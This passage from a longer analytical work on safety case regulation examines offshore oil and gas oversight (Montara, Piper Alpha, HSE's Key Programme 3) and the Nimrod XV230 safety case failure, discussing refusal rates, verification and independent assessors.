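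Operators could shop around in the same way at any reviewing body with several staff. An operator that gets an unwelcome answer from one specialist may rephrase the question and ask another. A shared record of queries and answers makes this harder, but the American engineers lacked access to computer systems that showed a well's history.

The agency also had less power to refuse than a safety case regulator. By law, it had to approve a plan for exploratory drilling unless the plan would probably cause serious harm. According to Flournoy and colleagues, the level of proof needed for a refusal was rarely available. Under a safety case regime, an operator that cannot show its plan is safe has failed to make its case. In the United States, missing information favoured the operator, which therefore had little reason to supply more than the agency asked for.

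Flournoy and colleagues concluded that the industry had captured the agency over several administrations. They wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, so their language may be harsher than a neutral reader's. But the inspector general's findings also suggest capture. Weaver also describes an agency short of money and training, and those shortages probably explain some of its failures better than loyalty to the industry does.

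### Deadlines and the cost of delay

At Montara, time pressure made assurances harder to resist. The commission heard that a drilling rig cost about A$500,000 to A$1 million a day. At 2.37 pm on Friday 6 March 2009, the company applied for approval of work it planned for that weekend, although it could apparently have applied the day before. The department gave preliminary approval that day and confirmed it on the Monday, assuming the company had already done the work. If the engineer had found a problem over the weekend, he could have done little about it.

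The Northern Territory defended urgent approvals by pointing out that Victoria also considered some requests at less than 24 hours' notice. It argued that what matters is whether the regulator has enough information and time. This is reasonable, because drilling produces unexpected problems that need quick decisions. Borthwick answered that regulators should discourage urgent requests and tell operators not to expect approval if the information or time is insufficient.

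ONR also protects the scope of an assessment with its rule that operators' deadlines may set the order of work but not its depth. In practice, this rule is hard to reconcile with Dallas's advice to take fewer samples when time is short. If an operator submits its case a month late and the start date doesn't move, the inspector has a month less and reads fewer samples, so the operator's deadline ends up reducing the depth of the assessment.

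Delay is also the reviewer's strongest sanction. PTTEP Australasia estimated that using a cap instead of a cement plug would save US$50,000 in rig time, but one day's delay would have cost roughly ten times as much. If the company had thought there was more than about a one-in-ten chance that questions about the cap would hold up the rig for a day, the plug would have been cheaper. Because the regulator approved such requests within the hour, the risk of delay gave the company no reason to choose the plug.

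The department could not have relied on fines instead. The maximum fine for continuing work on a well with an uncontrolled hazard was A$5,500, about what the rig cost every 16 minutes. The government could also cancel a production licence, but Borthwick found no clear power to suspend one. This left a gap in the middle of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, between a small fine and cancellation. The gap mattered less than it might have because the department could have stopped the work by not approving it.

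### Refusal and the steps before it

A safety case regulator has the same advantage. Under the 2005 regulations, an operator committed no offence by submitting an incomplete or late case, only by running the installation without an accepted one. HSE could therefore keep a platform closed by withholding acceptance, without having to prove in court that the platform was dangerous.

HSE could refuse a safety case if the factual information was incomplete, if the operator had missed hazards or assessed them badly enough to undermine its decisions, or if further measures to reduce risk were reasonably practicable. HSE could still accept a case despite evidence that the operator was breaking the law on major hazards, provided the case contained a plan to put each failure right. HSE told its inspectors that acceptance does not mean the installation is safe.

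For major modifications, the sanction was weaker than it looks. The operator had to submit a revised case three months in advance, but it could start the work before HSE accepted the revision and needed acceptance only to bring the modification into use. By then it might have spent most of the money, and an inspector who objected late would be asking it to remove new equipment.

Regulators usually try to get the operator to fix a case before they refuse it. Hudson promised in 1994 that HSE would never reject a case without first giving the operator a chance to resolve the problem. The Australian well regulations let the regulator require changes to a company's plan, though the company could object. The regulator could also withdraw its acceptance later. ONR may require an improvement before it gives permission, or give permission and track the improvement through an action plan. Dallas nevertheless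 tells inspectors not to be "unduly reticent" about rejecting a case that fails to demonstrate safety, and to tell the operator exactly where the case falls short.

ONR also rates the submissions it assesses for formal permission.

| Rating | What the inspector finds | What happens to the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The case generally meets relevant good practice, with at most minor shortfalls | The inspector recommends granting it |
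| Amber | Significant shortfalls, or a systematic failure in the quality of the case | ONR considers withholding it and follows up the improvements |
| Red | Major failures to meet established standards, or inadequacies that need prompt intervention | ONR withholds it, and directs a shutdown if the case was meant to justify continued operation |

Dallas expects most operators to get mainly green ratings. The inspector rates the case as the operator formally submitted it, before any improvements that ONR secured. An operator can therefore receive an amber rating and still get permission once it has made the changes. Problems in the original submission still affect the rating even if the final version is good, which directs ONR's attention to the operator's own checks, which should have caught them.

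### What a low refusal rate shows

Outright refusal seems to be rare. HSE refused none of the first wave of offshore cases, and refusing many would have been difficult. At the end of May 1995, six months before the deadline, HSE had received 243 cases that needed formal acceptance and had accepted 102 (Hansard, 1995). The other 141 were still open, and refusing one could have closed a working platform.

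HSE's later figures, in its *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022), show 492 assessments of offshore cases between 2017 and 2021 but do not separate acceptances from refusals.

A regulator that never refuses a case may be reviewing very well or very badly. Suppose two regulators each receive 100 cases, 30 of which have a serious flaw. One regulator finds 24 of the flaws and gets the operators to correct them all. The other finds three and gets those corrected. Neither refuses a case, but the first accepts six flawed cases and the second accepts 27.

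A count of refusals also leaves out operators that give up, like the rig owner that withdrew its case during the first wave. Other owners may have decided not to submit cases they expected to fail, and nobody can count those owners.

Accepting a safety case also does not show that the installation is well run. Every operating installation must have an accepted case, yet in 2021 HSE's offshore inspectors rated 26 per cent of the topics they scored as poor or worse.

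A high refusal rate would also be ambiguous, because it might mean that the regulator is strict, that operators are careless, or that nobody has explained what an acceptable case looks like. Publishing better guidance would probably reduce refusals even if the regulator stayed just as strict.

Knowing what changed between the first submission and acceptance is more useful. HSE's analysis of its early formal notes shows that assessment changed some platforms even when HSE was refusing no safety cases. ONR's ratings could provide similar evidence, because they record the state of the case before the regulator intervened. But a regulator that overlooks most flaws will also give mostly green ratings, so the ratings are only as reliable as the questions the regulator asks. A second team could check the ratings by reassessing a few green-rated cases without seeing the first team's conclusions.

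## Checking the document against the installation

Even a case that deserved its green rating describes the installation as it was when the operator wrote it. Suppose the owner of the propane tank submitted an honest and complete case. Three years later, the owner has fitted a faster pump and tests the sensors twice a year instead of monthly, and one of the level sensors has stuck. The case still describes the old pump, working sensors and monthly tests.

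Changes to offshore installations are often gradual. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator tells its inspectors to look for temporary repairs, changes in the number of people on board, and wells that have begun to produce more water or hydrogen sulphide, which can corrode the pipework faster. British law requires operators to keep the safety case consistent with the installation's current state, and the five-yearly review is supposed to re-examine the case's basic assumptions. But a reviewer in an office can only consider changes that somebody has noticed and reported.

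### Two inspections of Piper Alpha

An inspector who visits the installation may not notice them either. Inspectors from the Department of Energy, the offshore regulator at the time, visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before the explosion. Cullen compared their findings with the evidence at his inquiry and called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety", as Steinzor quotes him. He had allowed for the inspectors only taking samples, but they had still missed several clear-cut deficiencies that he thought they could readily have found.

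Vielvoye describes some of the problems that came out at the inquiry. Scale would have blocked many of the nozzles meant to spray water on a fire, a long-standing fault that an inspector could probably have found by asking the crew to turn on the water. The crew kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control during diving, although someone had recommended a change. Critics had also found fault with shift handovers after a worker died in September 1987, nine months before the second inspection.

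Cullen said that persistent under-manning and inadequate guidance had made the inspections less effective. In the Commons, the opposition's energy spokesman said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations and that nine of 46 posts in its safety section were vacant (Hansard). Another MP later said that half of all inspectors' posts were vacant. According to a government written answer (Hansard, 1990), there were 50 specialists for 63 posts in March 1990. These counts cover different staff at different dates, but they all show a shortage.

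More inspectors would not have solved the whole problem. Cullen doubted whether this type of inspection could ever be an effective way to assess how an operator managed safety. After a visit, the inspector wrote in the operator's logbook what the operator had to do or stop doing, according to an answer in Hansard (1988). The operator could then correct each item without anyone asking why its own checks had missed it. The energy secretary defended the inspectors by saying that they had found some deficiencies on Piper Alpha and that the courts had convicted Occidental over some of them. He also told MPs that Cullen had not questioned the inspection system "in its own terms", which is hard to reconcile with Cullen's words.

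All this happened before offshore safety cases existed, so it is not evidence against them. The inspectors had no document from Occidental arguing which equipment mattered most and how well it had to work. In March 1991, the energy secretary said that under the new regime the regulator would probe the operator's assessments, audit its monitoring and "test the actual results" (Hansard (1991)).

### Following a claim to the equipment

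HSE's inspectors now look for what Potter and Holroyd call a "line of sight" from the hazards in the safety case to the equipment that controls them. An example is the temporary refuge, where a platform's crew shelters during an emergency. Suppose the case claims that people could survive there for an hour with gas outside. The claim depends on dampers, which are flaps in the ventilation ducts that must shut when a detector senses gas. An inspector could trace it like this:

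1. The case identifies the dampers as safety-critical, meaning that their failure could contribute substantially to a major accident or that their purpose is to prevent or limit one.
2. A performance standard states what the dampers must do in terms that someone can measure, such as closing within five seconds.
3. The work order for the technician who tests them gives the same figure.
4. The maintenance record shows the result, any fault, who heard about it and whether anyone has repaired it.
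5. On the platform, the crew sets off the detector and the inspector times the dampers.
6. The technician can explain what the dampers are for, and the manager knows what the crew must do if they fail.

The chain can break at any of these steps. *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (Powell, 2008) describes what HSE's inspectors found when Powell was head of its offshore division. Some companies used the same performance standard on all their installations, although the equipment differed. Tests often had no pass criterion, so managers onshore couldn't tell whether the equipment was good enough. Without a criterion, a technician can truthfully record that they tested a damper, but the record won't support the claim in the safety case.

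Powell also reported too little "full loop" testing, which checks a safety system from end to end. If technicians test the detector in March and the dampers in June, both may pass even though the cable between them is broken. Reviewers who divide a safety case by discipline can likewise miss problems in the connections between their parts.

HSE's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition* sets out the minimum that maintenance records should contain. Besides the test results, they should show whether the maintenance weakens a protective system and what extra precautions the operator takes in the meantime. An inspector can use these records to check for gaps that are unlikely to appear in the safety case, such as a fire pump being out of service for three weeks while the platform keeps producing gas.

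The last step is to check what workers understand. Powell found evidence that offshore workers did not understand how the safety case related to the equipment they maintained. To explore this, Potter and Holroyd recommend asking open questions, which they call a "coaching style" of inspection. A technician will probably say yes if asked whether the dampers work, but has to know something about them to explain what could stop them closing.

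### Independent verification

HSE inspects an installation at most twice a year, and a platform has far more safety-critical equipment than an inspector can test in a visit, so other people do most of the checking. The operator's own maintenance and testing is called assurance. Step Change in Safety's *Assurance and Verification practitioners' guide 2018* (2018) distinguishes this from verification, in which an "independent and competent person", usually a specialist company, checks the operator's assurance.

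Britain had a forerunner of this system long before safety cases. The government introduced certification in 1971, after the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in 1965, killing 13 people. It modelled the scheme on the way classification societies survey ships. The Department of Energy appointed six bodies to judge whether installations were fit for use, and audited their work. Operators chose one and paid it. In 1990 these bodies were doing the work of 450 full-time staff, according to the energy secretary, while the department had just over 120 officials working on safety. Certification therefore gave a small regulator several times as much checking as it could have done itself, but it did not prevent the disaster on Piper Alpha, where Lloyd's Register was the certifying body.

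After Cullen's report, HSE replaced certification with verification. The operator lists its safety-critical equipment and agrees with the verifier on a written scheme for examining it. According to HSE's *Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (2012), the verifier has to establish that the equipment is suitable and will remain so, and the operator must act on the findings. HSE's *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable'* adds that the scheme should include checking whether the performance standards are still valid as technology and knowledge change. For example, a verifier who only confirmed that a damper met its five-second standard would not notice if five seconds were too slow.

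The change also made the operator responsible for ensuring that its verifier is competent, whereas the government had chosen the certifying bodies. In its guide to the 2005 regulations, HSE notes that the verifier has no legal duties under them. If verification is poor, HSE acts against the operator, though it can examine the verifier's work as part of an inspection. This keeps the operator responsible for its own safety, but it gives the regulator less direct control over the people it relies on for most of the checking.

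The industry has great confidence in verification. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, its trade association, Oil and Gas UK, told Parliament that verification made such an event less likely in British waters. The European Union later required it for all offshore installations in its members' waters. The operator must also consider the verifier's comments and then state in the safety case that its protective equipment and maintenance scheme are suitable.

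Potter and Holroyd, who work for HSE, were less confident. They found that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date view of how the hazards in the case related to the equipment on the list. Without that view, a verifier can confirm that the listed equipment works but cannot tell whether the list is complete. They recall a floating rig from the days of certification that had no system to detect cracks passing right through its critical structural members. Its designers had advised the company about this, but the company had not understood why it mattered.

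### Key Programme 3

The best evidence of how well British installations matched their safety cases comes from Key Programme 3, an inspection campaign that HSE ran from 2004 to 2007. Much of the equipment in the North Sea had reached or passed the end of its design life. Companies had cut staff and maintenance when oil prices were low in the 1990s, and in 2002 two people had died as a direct result of equipment in poor condition.

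HSE inspected nearly 100 installations run by 33 companies. According to the trade publication Offshore Technology, this was about 40 per cent of the installations in British waters. By law, each needed an accepted safety case to operate. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes the method. A team of three, usually two specialists from different disciplines and a general inspector, put standard questions to the company onshore and offshore. They rated each topic green if it was in order, amber for an isolated failure or an incomplete system, red for a major failing or a breach of the law, and white if they had not tested it. They also rated the condition of the plant and the results of tests on individual safety systems, such as emergency shutdown valves and ventilation dampers. A central committee then gave each installation one overall rating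 per topic, so that HSE could compare installations across the industry.

Fifty-eight per cent of the installations received a red or amber rating for the physical state of the plant, and Offshore Technology reports that 16 per cent of these were red. An amber rating could mean a single isolated failure, so these ratings do not show that more than half of the installations were about to have an accident. Powell reported that the main structures, pipes and vessels containing oil and gas were in reasonably good order. Valves and other secondary equipment were still deteriorating.

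The results for the refuges were more worrying. Steinzor reports that the ventilation systems meant to keep gas out failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. Powell singled out refuge ventilation, refuge doors and water deluge as concerns even on mobile drilling rigs, which were otherwise in better condition than other installations. He noted that all three had been key issues on Piper Alpha.

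A failure rate like this can undermine the calculations in a safety case. Suppose an operator estimates that gas will surround the refuge once in 1,000 years and that the dampers will fail to close one time in 100. Gas would then enter the refuge about once in 100,000 years. If the dampers really fail half the time, gas would enter once in 2,000 years, which is 50 times the estimated risk. An assessor who checked only the arithmetic would not find the problem, because the arithmetic is correct. The actual test results do not allow such a precise correction, because a damper that failed "to some degree" might still have kept out most of the gas.

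HSE also found that management systems often varied considerably between installations run by the same company. Small samples depend on the assumption that a company's faults share a cause, and this finding counts against it, so an inspector who finds one platform in good order still has to visit the others.

The safety cases contained some wishful thinking. According to Powell, many companies claimed that their safety management was better than average because they were continuously improving it, but few had any formal arrangements for doing so. It is hard for an assessor to refute such a claim from the document alone, but an inspector can ask the company to name three improvements from the past year and who approved them.

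Mobile rigs may have done better because other people had reasons to check them. Powell suggested that customers audited them before and during a hire, classification societies surveyed them regularly, and owners kept them in good repair because a rig, unlike a fixed platform, has a resale value. Rigs are also simpler and do not process large amounts of oil and gas. The programme included only ten rigs, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

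### What critics and the industry made of it

Steinzor called Key Programme 3 a damning indictment of safety offshore. She argued that a regulator with real influence would have stopped companies from shedding the engineers they needed to maintain their platforms. She also suspected that safety cases were too abstract to affect maintenance or what workers knew about their equipment. Outsiders could not check this because the cases are confidential.

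*Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (Whyte, 1999) had reached a similar conclusion before the programme began. For this doctoral thesis, Whyte interviewed offshore workers, onshore managers and front-line inspectors about the effects of a cost-cutting campaign that the oil companies had launched in 1993. He concluded that the new regime had been unable to protect workers, and that HSE had "systematically failed" to prevent its gradual deterioration. He also examined whether workers were still afraid of losing their jobs if they raised safety concerns, a fear that would weaken any inspection that depends on what the crew says.

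Whyte worked within a Marxist theory of the state and argued openly for research from a particular standpoint, so readers who do not share his framework may discount some of his conclusions. But HSE later gave much the same account of the cause. Powell traced the decline in equipment to the low oil prices and cost-cutting of the 1990s, the period Whyte had studied. The sociologist Charles Woolfson gave an early example in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*, writing that a government inspection had found serious maintenance shortfalls on Piper Bravo, another North Sea platform. According to some of his sources, 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly when the platform shut down.

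Oil and Gas UK accepted that operators had cut maintenance too far when prices were low, and said the industry had spent about £1.5 billion on the condition of its installations in 2008. But it did not accept that the installations had been unsafe, arguing that HSE would then have had a duty to shut them down. This argument is weak because a regulator's decision not to close a platform doesn't prove that the platform is safe. HSE had served 18 formal notices over the condition of equipment between March 2005 and October 2007, on companies including Shell, BP and Total. *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* (Izundu, 2007) reports that in November 2007 HSE warned companies they would face closure or prosecution if they did not improve.

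The industry also argued that the worst problems were in equipment not critical to safety. HSE replied that the distinction was less clear than companies thought, because a neglected utility system can stop a critical one from working in an emergency. The test results for refuge ventilation are more direct evidence against the industry's argument, since that equipment is plainly critical.

Key Programme 3 is strong evidence that accepting a safety case does not ensure equipment is kept in good repair, but much weaker evidence for Steinzor's argument that the safety case regime failed. HSE had no comparable survey from before 1992, and Steinzor did not cite one from the Gulf of Mexico, so we can't tell whether the platforms would have been in better or worse condition under another system. HSE also found the problem itself and published it, but only twelve years after the deadline for accepting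 the first cases, and the decline had begun in the 1990s.

### Did the regime make platforms safer?

HSE's 1995 interim evaluation is the main official evidence that it did. Managers told researchers from Aberdeen University that the regulations had focused attention on the most important risks, and workers said they felt more confident about safety. By the end of that year, companies would have spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying. Workers' greater confidence is hard to reconcile with Whyte's findings, but he wrote four years later, when cost-cutting had had more time to take effect.

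The evaluation reported a substantial reduction in risk, for which HSE relied on figures from a limited number of the safety cases it had assessed. The figures were operators' calculations of how much safer a platform should be if its equipment worked as the case assumed. Some of the reduction was surely real, because companies had fitted new valves and protected their refuges. But Key Programme 3 later showed that refuge equipment, at least, often did not work as it should, which HSE could not have discovered from the figures in the cases.

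Accident statistics avoid this problem, but they can be a poor guide to major hazards. The number of major injuries offshore fell by 40 per cent, from 75 in 1998/99 to 45 in 2007/08. Most such injuries come from slips, trips and machinery, so a company can reduce them while its gas pipes corrode. An HSE manager told Offshore Technology that this was roughly what had happened, because the industry had concentrated on everyday hazards at the expense of major ones.

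Steinzor compared injuries among drilling crews in American and European waters, using figures from the drilling contractors' association. She was surprised that the difference was not larger, given how badly the American regulator had performed. The rates below come from the totals she gives for 2007 to 2009.

| Per million hours worked | American waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries needing medical treatment | 2.7 | 2.1 |
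| Injuries leading to restricted work | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The European rates are about 20% and 50% lower, respectively, which is not trivial. But companies report these figures voluntarily and nobody audits them. The figures also cover all of Europe, including countries whose regimes differ from Britain's. Steinzor herself warned that injury rates are a poor guide to disaster risk.

Oil and gas leaks are more relevant, since any of them could ignite. In 2008 Oil and Gas UK said the largest releases had fallen from about 20 a year to four or five. But HSE's manager said leaks were rising. The two may have been counting different things, because the official figures also include a larger class of "significant" releases. There were 113 major and significant releases in 2001/02, and the Health and Safety Laboratory investigated why the number had been rising in the years before its study, according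 to Offshore's *Report investigates trend in increasing hydrocarbon releases*. Even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to safety cases, since HSE was also campaigning against leaks and the industry was changing its equipment.

Britain has not had another Piper Alpha, which defenders of the regime also cite in its favour, but disasters of that size are so rare that luck could explain their absence. If Britain would have had one every 25 years on average without safety cases, the chance of having none in the 31 years since every installation needed an accepted case would still be e^(−31/25), or about 29 per cent.

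### The record since 2008

At a debate marking the twentieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, the government asked HSE to review what the industry had done about the findings of Key Programme 3. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) reported good progress on the condition of plant, but said companies needed to do more to maintain it. The Key Programme 3 inspections had found backlogs of up to 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance. From 2011 to 2013 HSE ran another campaign, Key Programme 4, on how companies managed ageing installations.

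The backlogs grew again after 2009. According to Offshore Engineer (2016), some people in the industry attributed this to Key Programme 3 itself, because companies that look harder at their equipment find more to repair. That is plausible, so a growing backlog can be a sign of better inspection as well as worse maintenance. But a company still has to consider how the unfinished jobs together affect safety. In November 2014 HSE served a notice on BP over the backlog at its Bruce facility, out of concern that nobody had done this.

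HSE's inspection ratings are more recent but rough. Inspectors rated 26 per cent of topics poor or worse in 2021, which probably overstates how common poor performance is, because they choose topics where they expect trouble.

The timeliness figures HSE reported for 2025–26 do not measure the state of the equipment. HSE could find out whether conditions have improved since 2007 by repeating the refuge tests from Key Programme 3 with the same scoring. It could choose some of the installations at random, so the results would also apply to those it did not visit.

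## Independent assessors and the Nimrod safety case

HSE's inspectors test some offshore equipment themselves but leave most of the checking to verifiers the operators choose and pay. A body that reviews safety cases can also hire outside experts when its own staff lack the knowledge. The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser for the safety case of its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but the adviser signed off the manufacturer's work without reading any of its reports.

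### Who hires the assessor

A second opinion on a safety case can come from a contractor who works for the regulator, from someone at the operator who did not help write it, or from an outside firm that the project hires.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the assessor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor to the regulator | The regulator, which may recover the cost from the operator | The regulator | What the operator has given the regulator, and its answers to questions |
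| Peer reviewer inside the operator | The operator | The operator's own procedures | Potentially everything, including early drafts |
| Firm hired by the project | The project that needs the approval | The project, sometimes within rules set by a regulator | What the project hands over |

ONR's contractors only advise, so an inspector still has to judge whether their advice is good. This can be difficult when ONR hired the contractor because its own inspectors did not know the subject. The inspector can at least ask the contractor to explain the reasoning and check that the report answers the question. In a narrow field such as reactor fuel, the few available experts may also have worked for the company whose case they are checking.

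A peer reviewer inside the operator usually has the best access to evidence, but the managers who want the case approved may also decide whether that reviewer is promoted.

A project that hires its own assessor can leave an awkward subject out of the contract, and can choose a less demanding assessor next time. This power to choose probably matters more than the payment. Operators also pay for HSE's time, but they can't replace HSE with a regulator that asks fewer questions.

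Even a well-meaning assessor may answer too narrow a question. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" (quoted in Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). They checked whether a company was following its accepted safety case, but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. The inspector thought some auditors lacked the skill to do more, while others may have believed that nobody expected more of them.

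### The loss of XV230

Nimrod XV230 entered RAF service in October 1969, the first aircraft of its type. On 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, it caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War. The fire began in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

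In December 2007 the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the loss of Nimrod XV230. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary.

Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot-air duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though it might have leaked from a coupling. Three design changes had created the danger. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a branch to it in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Both companies were forerunners of BAE Systems, which the ministry later hired to work on the safety case.

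The flaws had therefore been in the aircraft for at least 12 years when work on the safety case began in 2001. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed them and prevented the accident. This seems likely, since the duct could reach about 400 degrees, fuel was close to it, and Nimrods had been leaking fuel since the 1970s.

### How the safety case won approval

Defence regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Ministry of Defence project team that managed support for the Nimrod fleet was the customer for the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, in which it had to identify and assess the hazards. The project team carried out the third phase, which included deciding what to do about the remaining risks.

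QinetiQ, which was part of the ministry's research agency until 2001, acted as independent adviser. It should have checked that BAE Systems had categorised the risks properly and included evidence of how the aircraft's design or maintenance controlled them. But QinetiQ never clarified its role. The project team should also have appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the whole case, but it never properly did.

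BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups, so between 40 and 70 per cent of the hazards still needed work. For many of them, the reports contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the customer the impression at the 2004 handover meetings that it had finished the job properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. In his 2017 speech, he said that the parties signed off the supposedly complete case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

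QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without briefing them adequately, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports, contrary to the relevant regulations. The project team had not read the reports carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision.

The project team then had to settle the outstanding risks itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, an article by a specialist who advised HSE on the lessons of the accident, notes that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the safety case.

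A reviewer could have seen that the work was unfinished without knowing anything about aircraft. Checking five hazards at random would have given a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding at least one still open. Recognising that H73 was dangerous took more knowledge, but the number of open hazards was reason enough to withhold the signature.

The meaning of a signature may have been unclear. In 2007, the year after the accident, a Ministry of Defence procedure defined agreeing to a document as agreeing that it fairly represents the current situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory". By that definition, someone who knows very little about an aircraft can sign in good faith. A signature would be more useful if signatories also had to list the reports they had read and the hazards they had examined.

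Similar failures happen in less technical fields. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of illness. The plan claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible rate, and environmental health officers did not notice this when they inspected the butcher.

### "Safe anyway"

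Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption had fatally undermined the safety case process.

Because people assumed the Nimrod was already safe, they thought the safety case only had to document that, and they saw open hazards as unfinished paperwork. BAE Systems collected old design data and other historical records, which Haddon-Cave called an "archaeological" exercise, instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. The assumption also gave reviewers a reason not to read the reports, since they thought they already knew the answer. Leveson's objection about confirmation bias applies here to both the authors and the reviewers.

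Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The aircrew and maintainers could have described how the aircraft leaked and how crews refuelled it in practice. The analysts could have learned some of this by spending a day with the ground crew.

A long record of safe flying is evidence that a fleet is safe, but it could also be due to luck, as could the absence of another Piper Alpha. If a fleet suffered a certain kind of fire once every 30 years on average, it would have a 37 per cent chance of flying for 30 years without one. If it suffered one every ten years on average, the chance would still be 5 per cent.

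Most of the Nimrod's record also came from different conditions. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the RAF began to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s, over Kosovo and later Afghanistan and Iraq. The aircraft were getting older too, and Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft tended to describe them as they were designed and ignore the effects of age.

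### Expertise, time and independence

Shortage of time affected the project team most. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, Haddon-Cave describes a team that had to save money and reorganise while supporting operations in two wars. The team belonged to the ministry's logistics organisation, which had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years. The Nimrod's replacement was late, so the team also had to keep old aircraft flying longer than planned. The team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him who were responsible for airworthiness.

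Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained Baber's failures but did not excuse them. That seems fair. Settling dozens of hazards properly takes many weeks of skilled work, and a busy team might well do it badly. But the project lasted about four years, and reading enough of the reports to see that the hazards were still open would have taken a few hours. BAE Systems also rushed its work, though it charged several hundred thousand pounds.

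The project team probably lacked expertise too. The ministry had lost engineering skills, abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. Classing H73 as tolerable looks like a technical mistake that a more expert team might have avoided. A lack of expertise is harder to blame for the failures of BAE Systems and QinetiQ, which both employed many engineers. QinetiQ did not use its engineers' knowledge to examine the reports.

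None of the parties was fully independent. BAE Systems was judging designs inherited from its predecessor companies. The project team had to both keep the fleet available and decide whether it was safe. QinetiQ had no part in the design, but it was advising a customer that wanted the case finished. Haddon-Cave described QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant".

The parties could also rely on each other instead of checking. Suppose two reviewers each miss a serious flaw 30 per cent of the time. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. If the second trusts the first instead of checking, the figure stays at 30 per cent, but everyone else sees two signatures and feels safer. This may be worse than having one reviewer who knows that nobody else will catch a mistake.

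Two of the most serious failures don't fit any of these explanations well. BAE Systems dishonestly concealed how much work remained, and its interest in having the work accepted may have encouraged this. QinetiQ signed for work it had not read. If the ministry had only hired more experts or given them more time, the same failures could have happened again.

The ministry had received a good independent assessment of the fleet a few years earlier. In 1997 it asked its own Inspectorate of Flight Safety to review the Nimrods. In its report of July 1998, the inspectorate warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. These concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate had the access and expertise that an outside adviser might lack, but it could not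 make anyone act on its findings. It later disappeared in the reorganisations.

### Responses and criticism

BAE Systems and QinetiQ said little at first. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it.

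BAE Systems had some grounds to question the cause, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. But British civil accident investigators and the United States Air Force's safety centre had confirmed the main conclusions of the original military inquiry. The coroner at the crew's inquest took a different view of where the fuel came from, which Haddon-Cave rejected as contrary to the evidence. The criticism of the safety case does not depend on the cause, because BAE Systems had left a catastrophic fire hazard open and unclassified whether or not it destroyed XV230.

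In a statement published by WiredGov, the defence secretary accepted that the ministry had "failed in our duty" in key areas. He also said he was certain that the Nimrod remained safe to fly. By then the ministry had stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and begun closer inspections, which made his claim better founded than the old assumption. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber had already told the inquest that the aircraft would not have passed as safe to fly if his team had known what it knew later.

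Other critics thought Haddon-Cave had blamed the wrong people. He traced the decline in airworthiness management to the cuts that followed the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned critique, traces it to an RAF supply policy developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. According to the critique, Haddon-Cave had evidence of this and left it out of his report. It adds that Baber should have inherited a safety case his predecessors had kept up continuously, and that he did more than they had by commissioning one, however badly his staff managed the work.

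The inspectorate's report gives this criticism some support. It is dated 24 July 1998, the month the government published the defence review, so the cuts that followed the review cannot have caused the shortages the report described. The report also cited similar findings from visits to Kinloss over the previous two years. The decline must therefore have begun before 1998, at least in staffing and experience. The report does not show that the decline began in 1987, or that one policy caused it.

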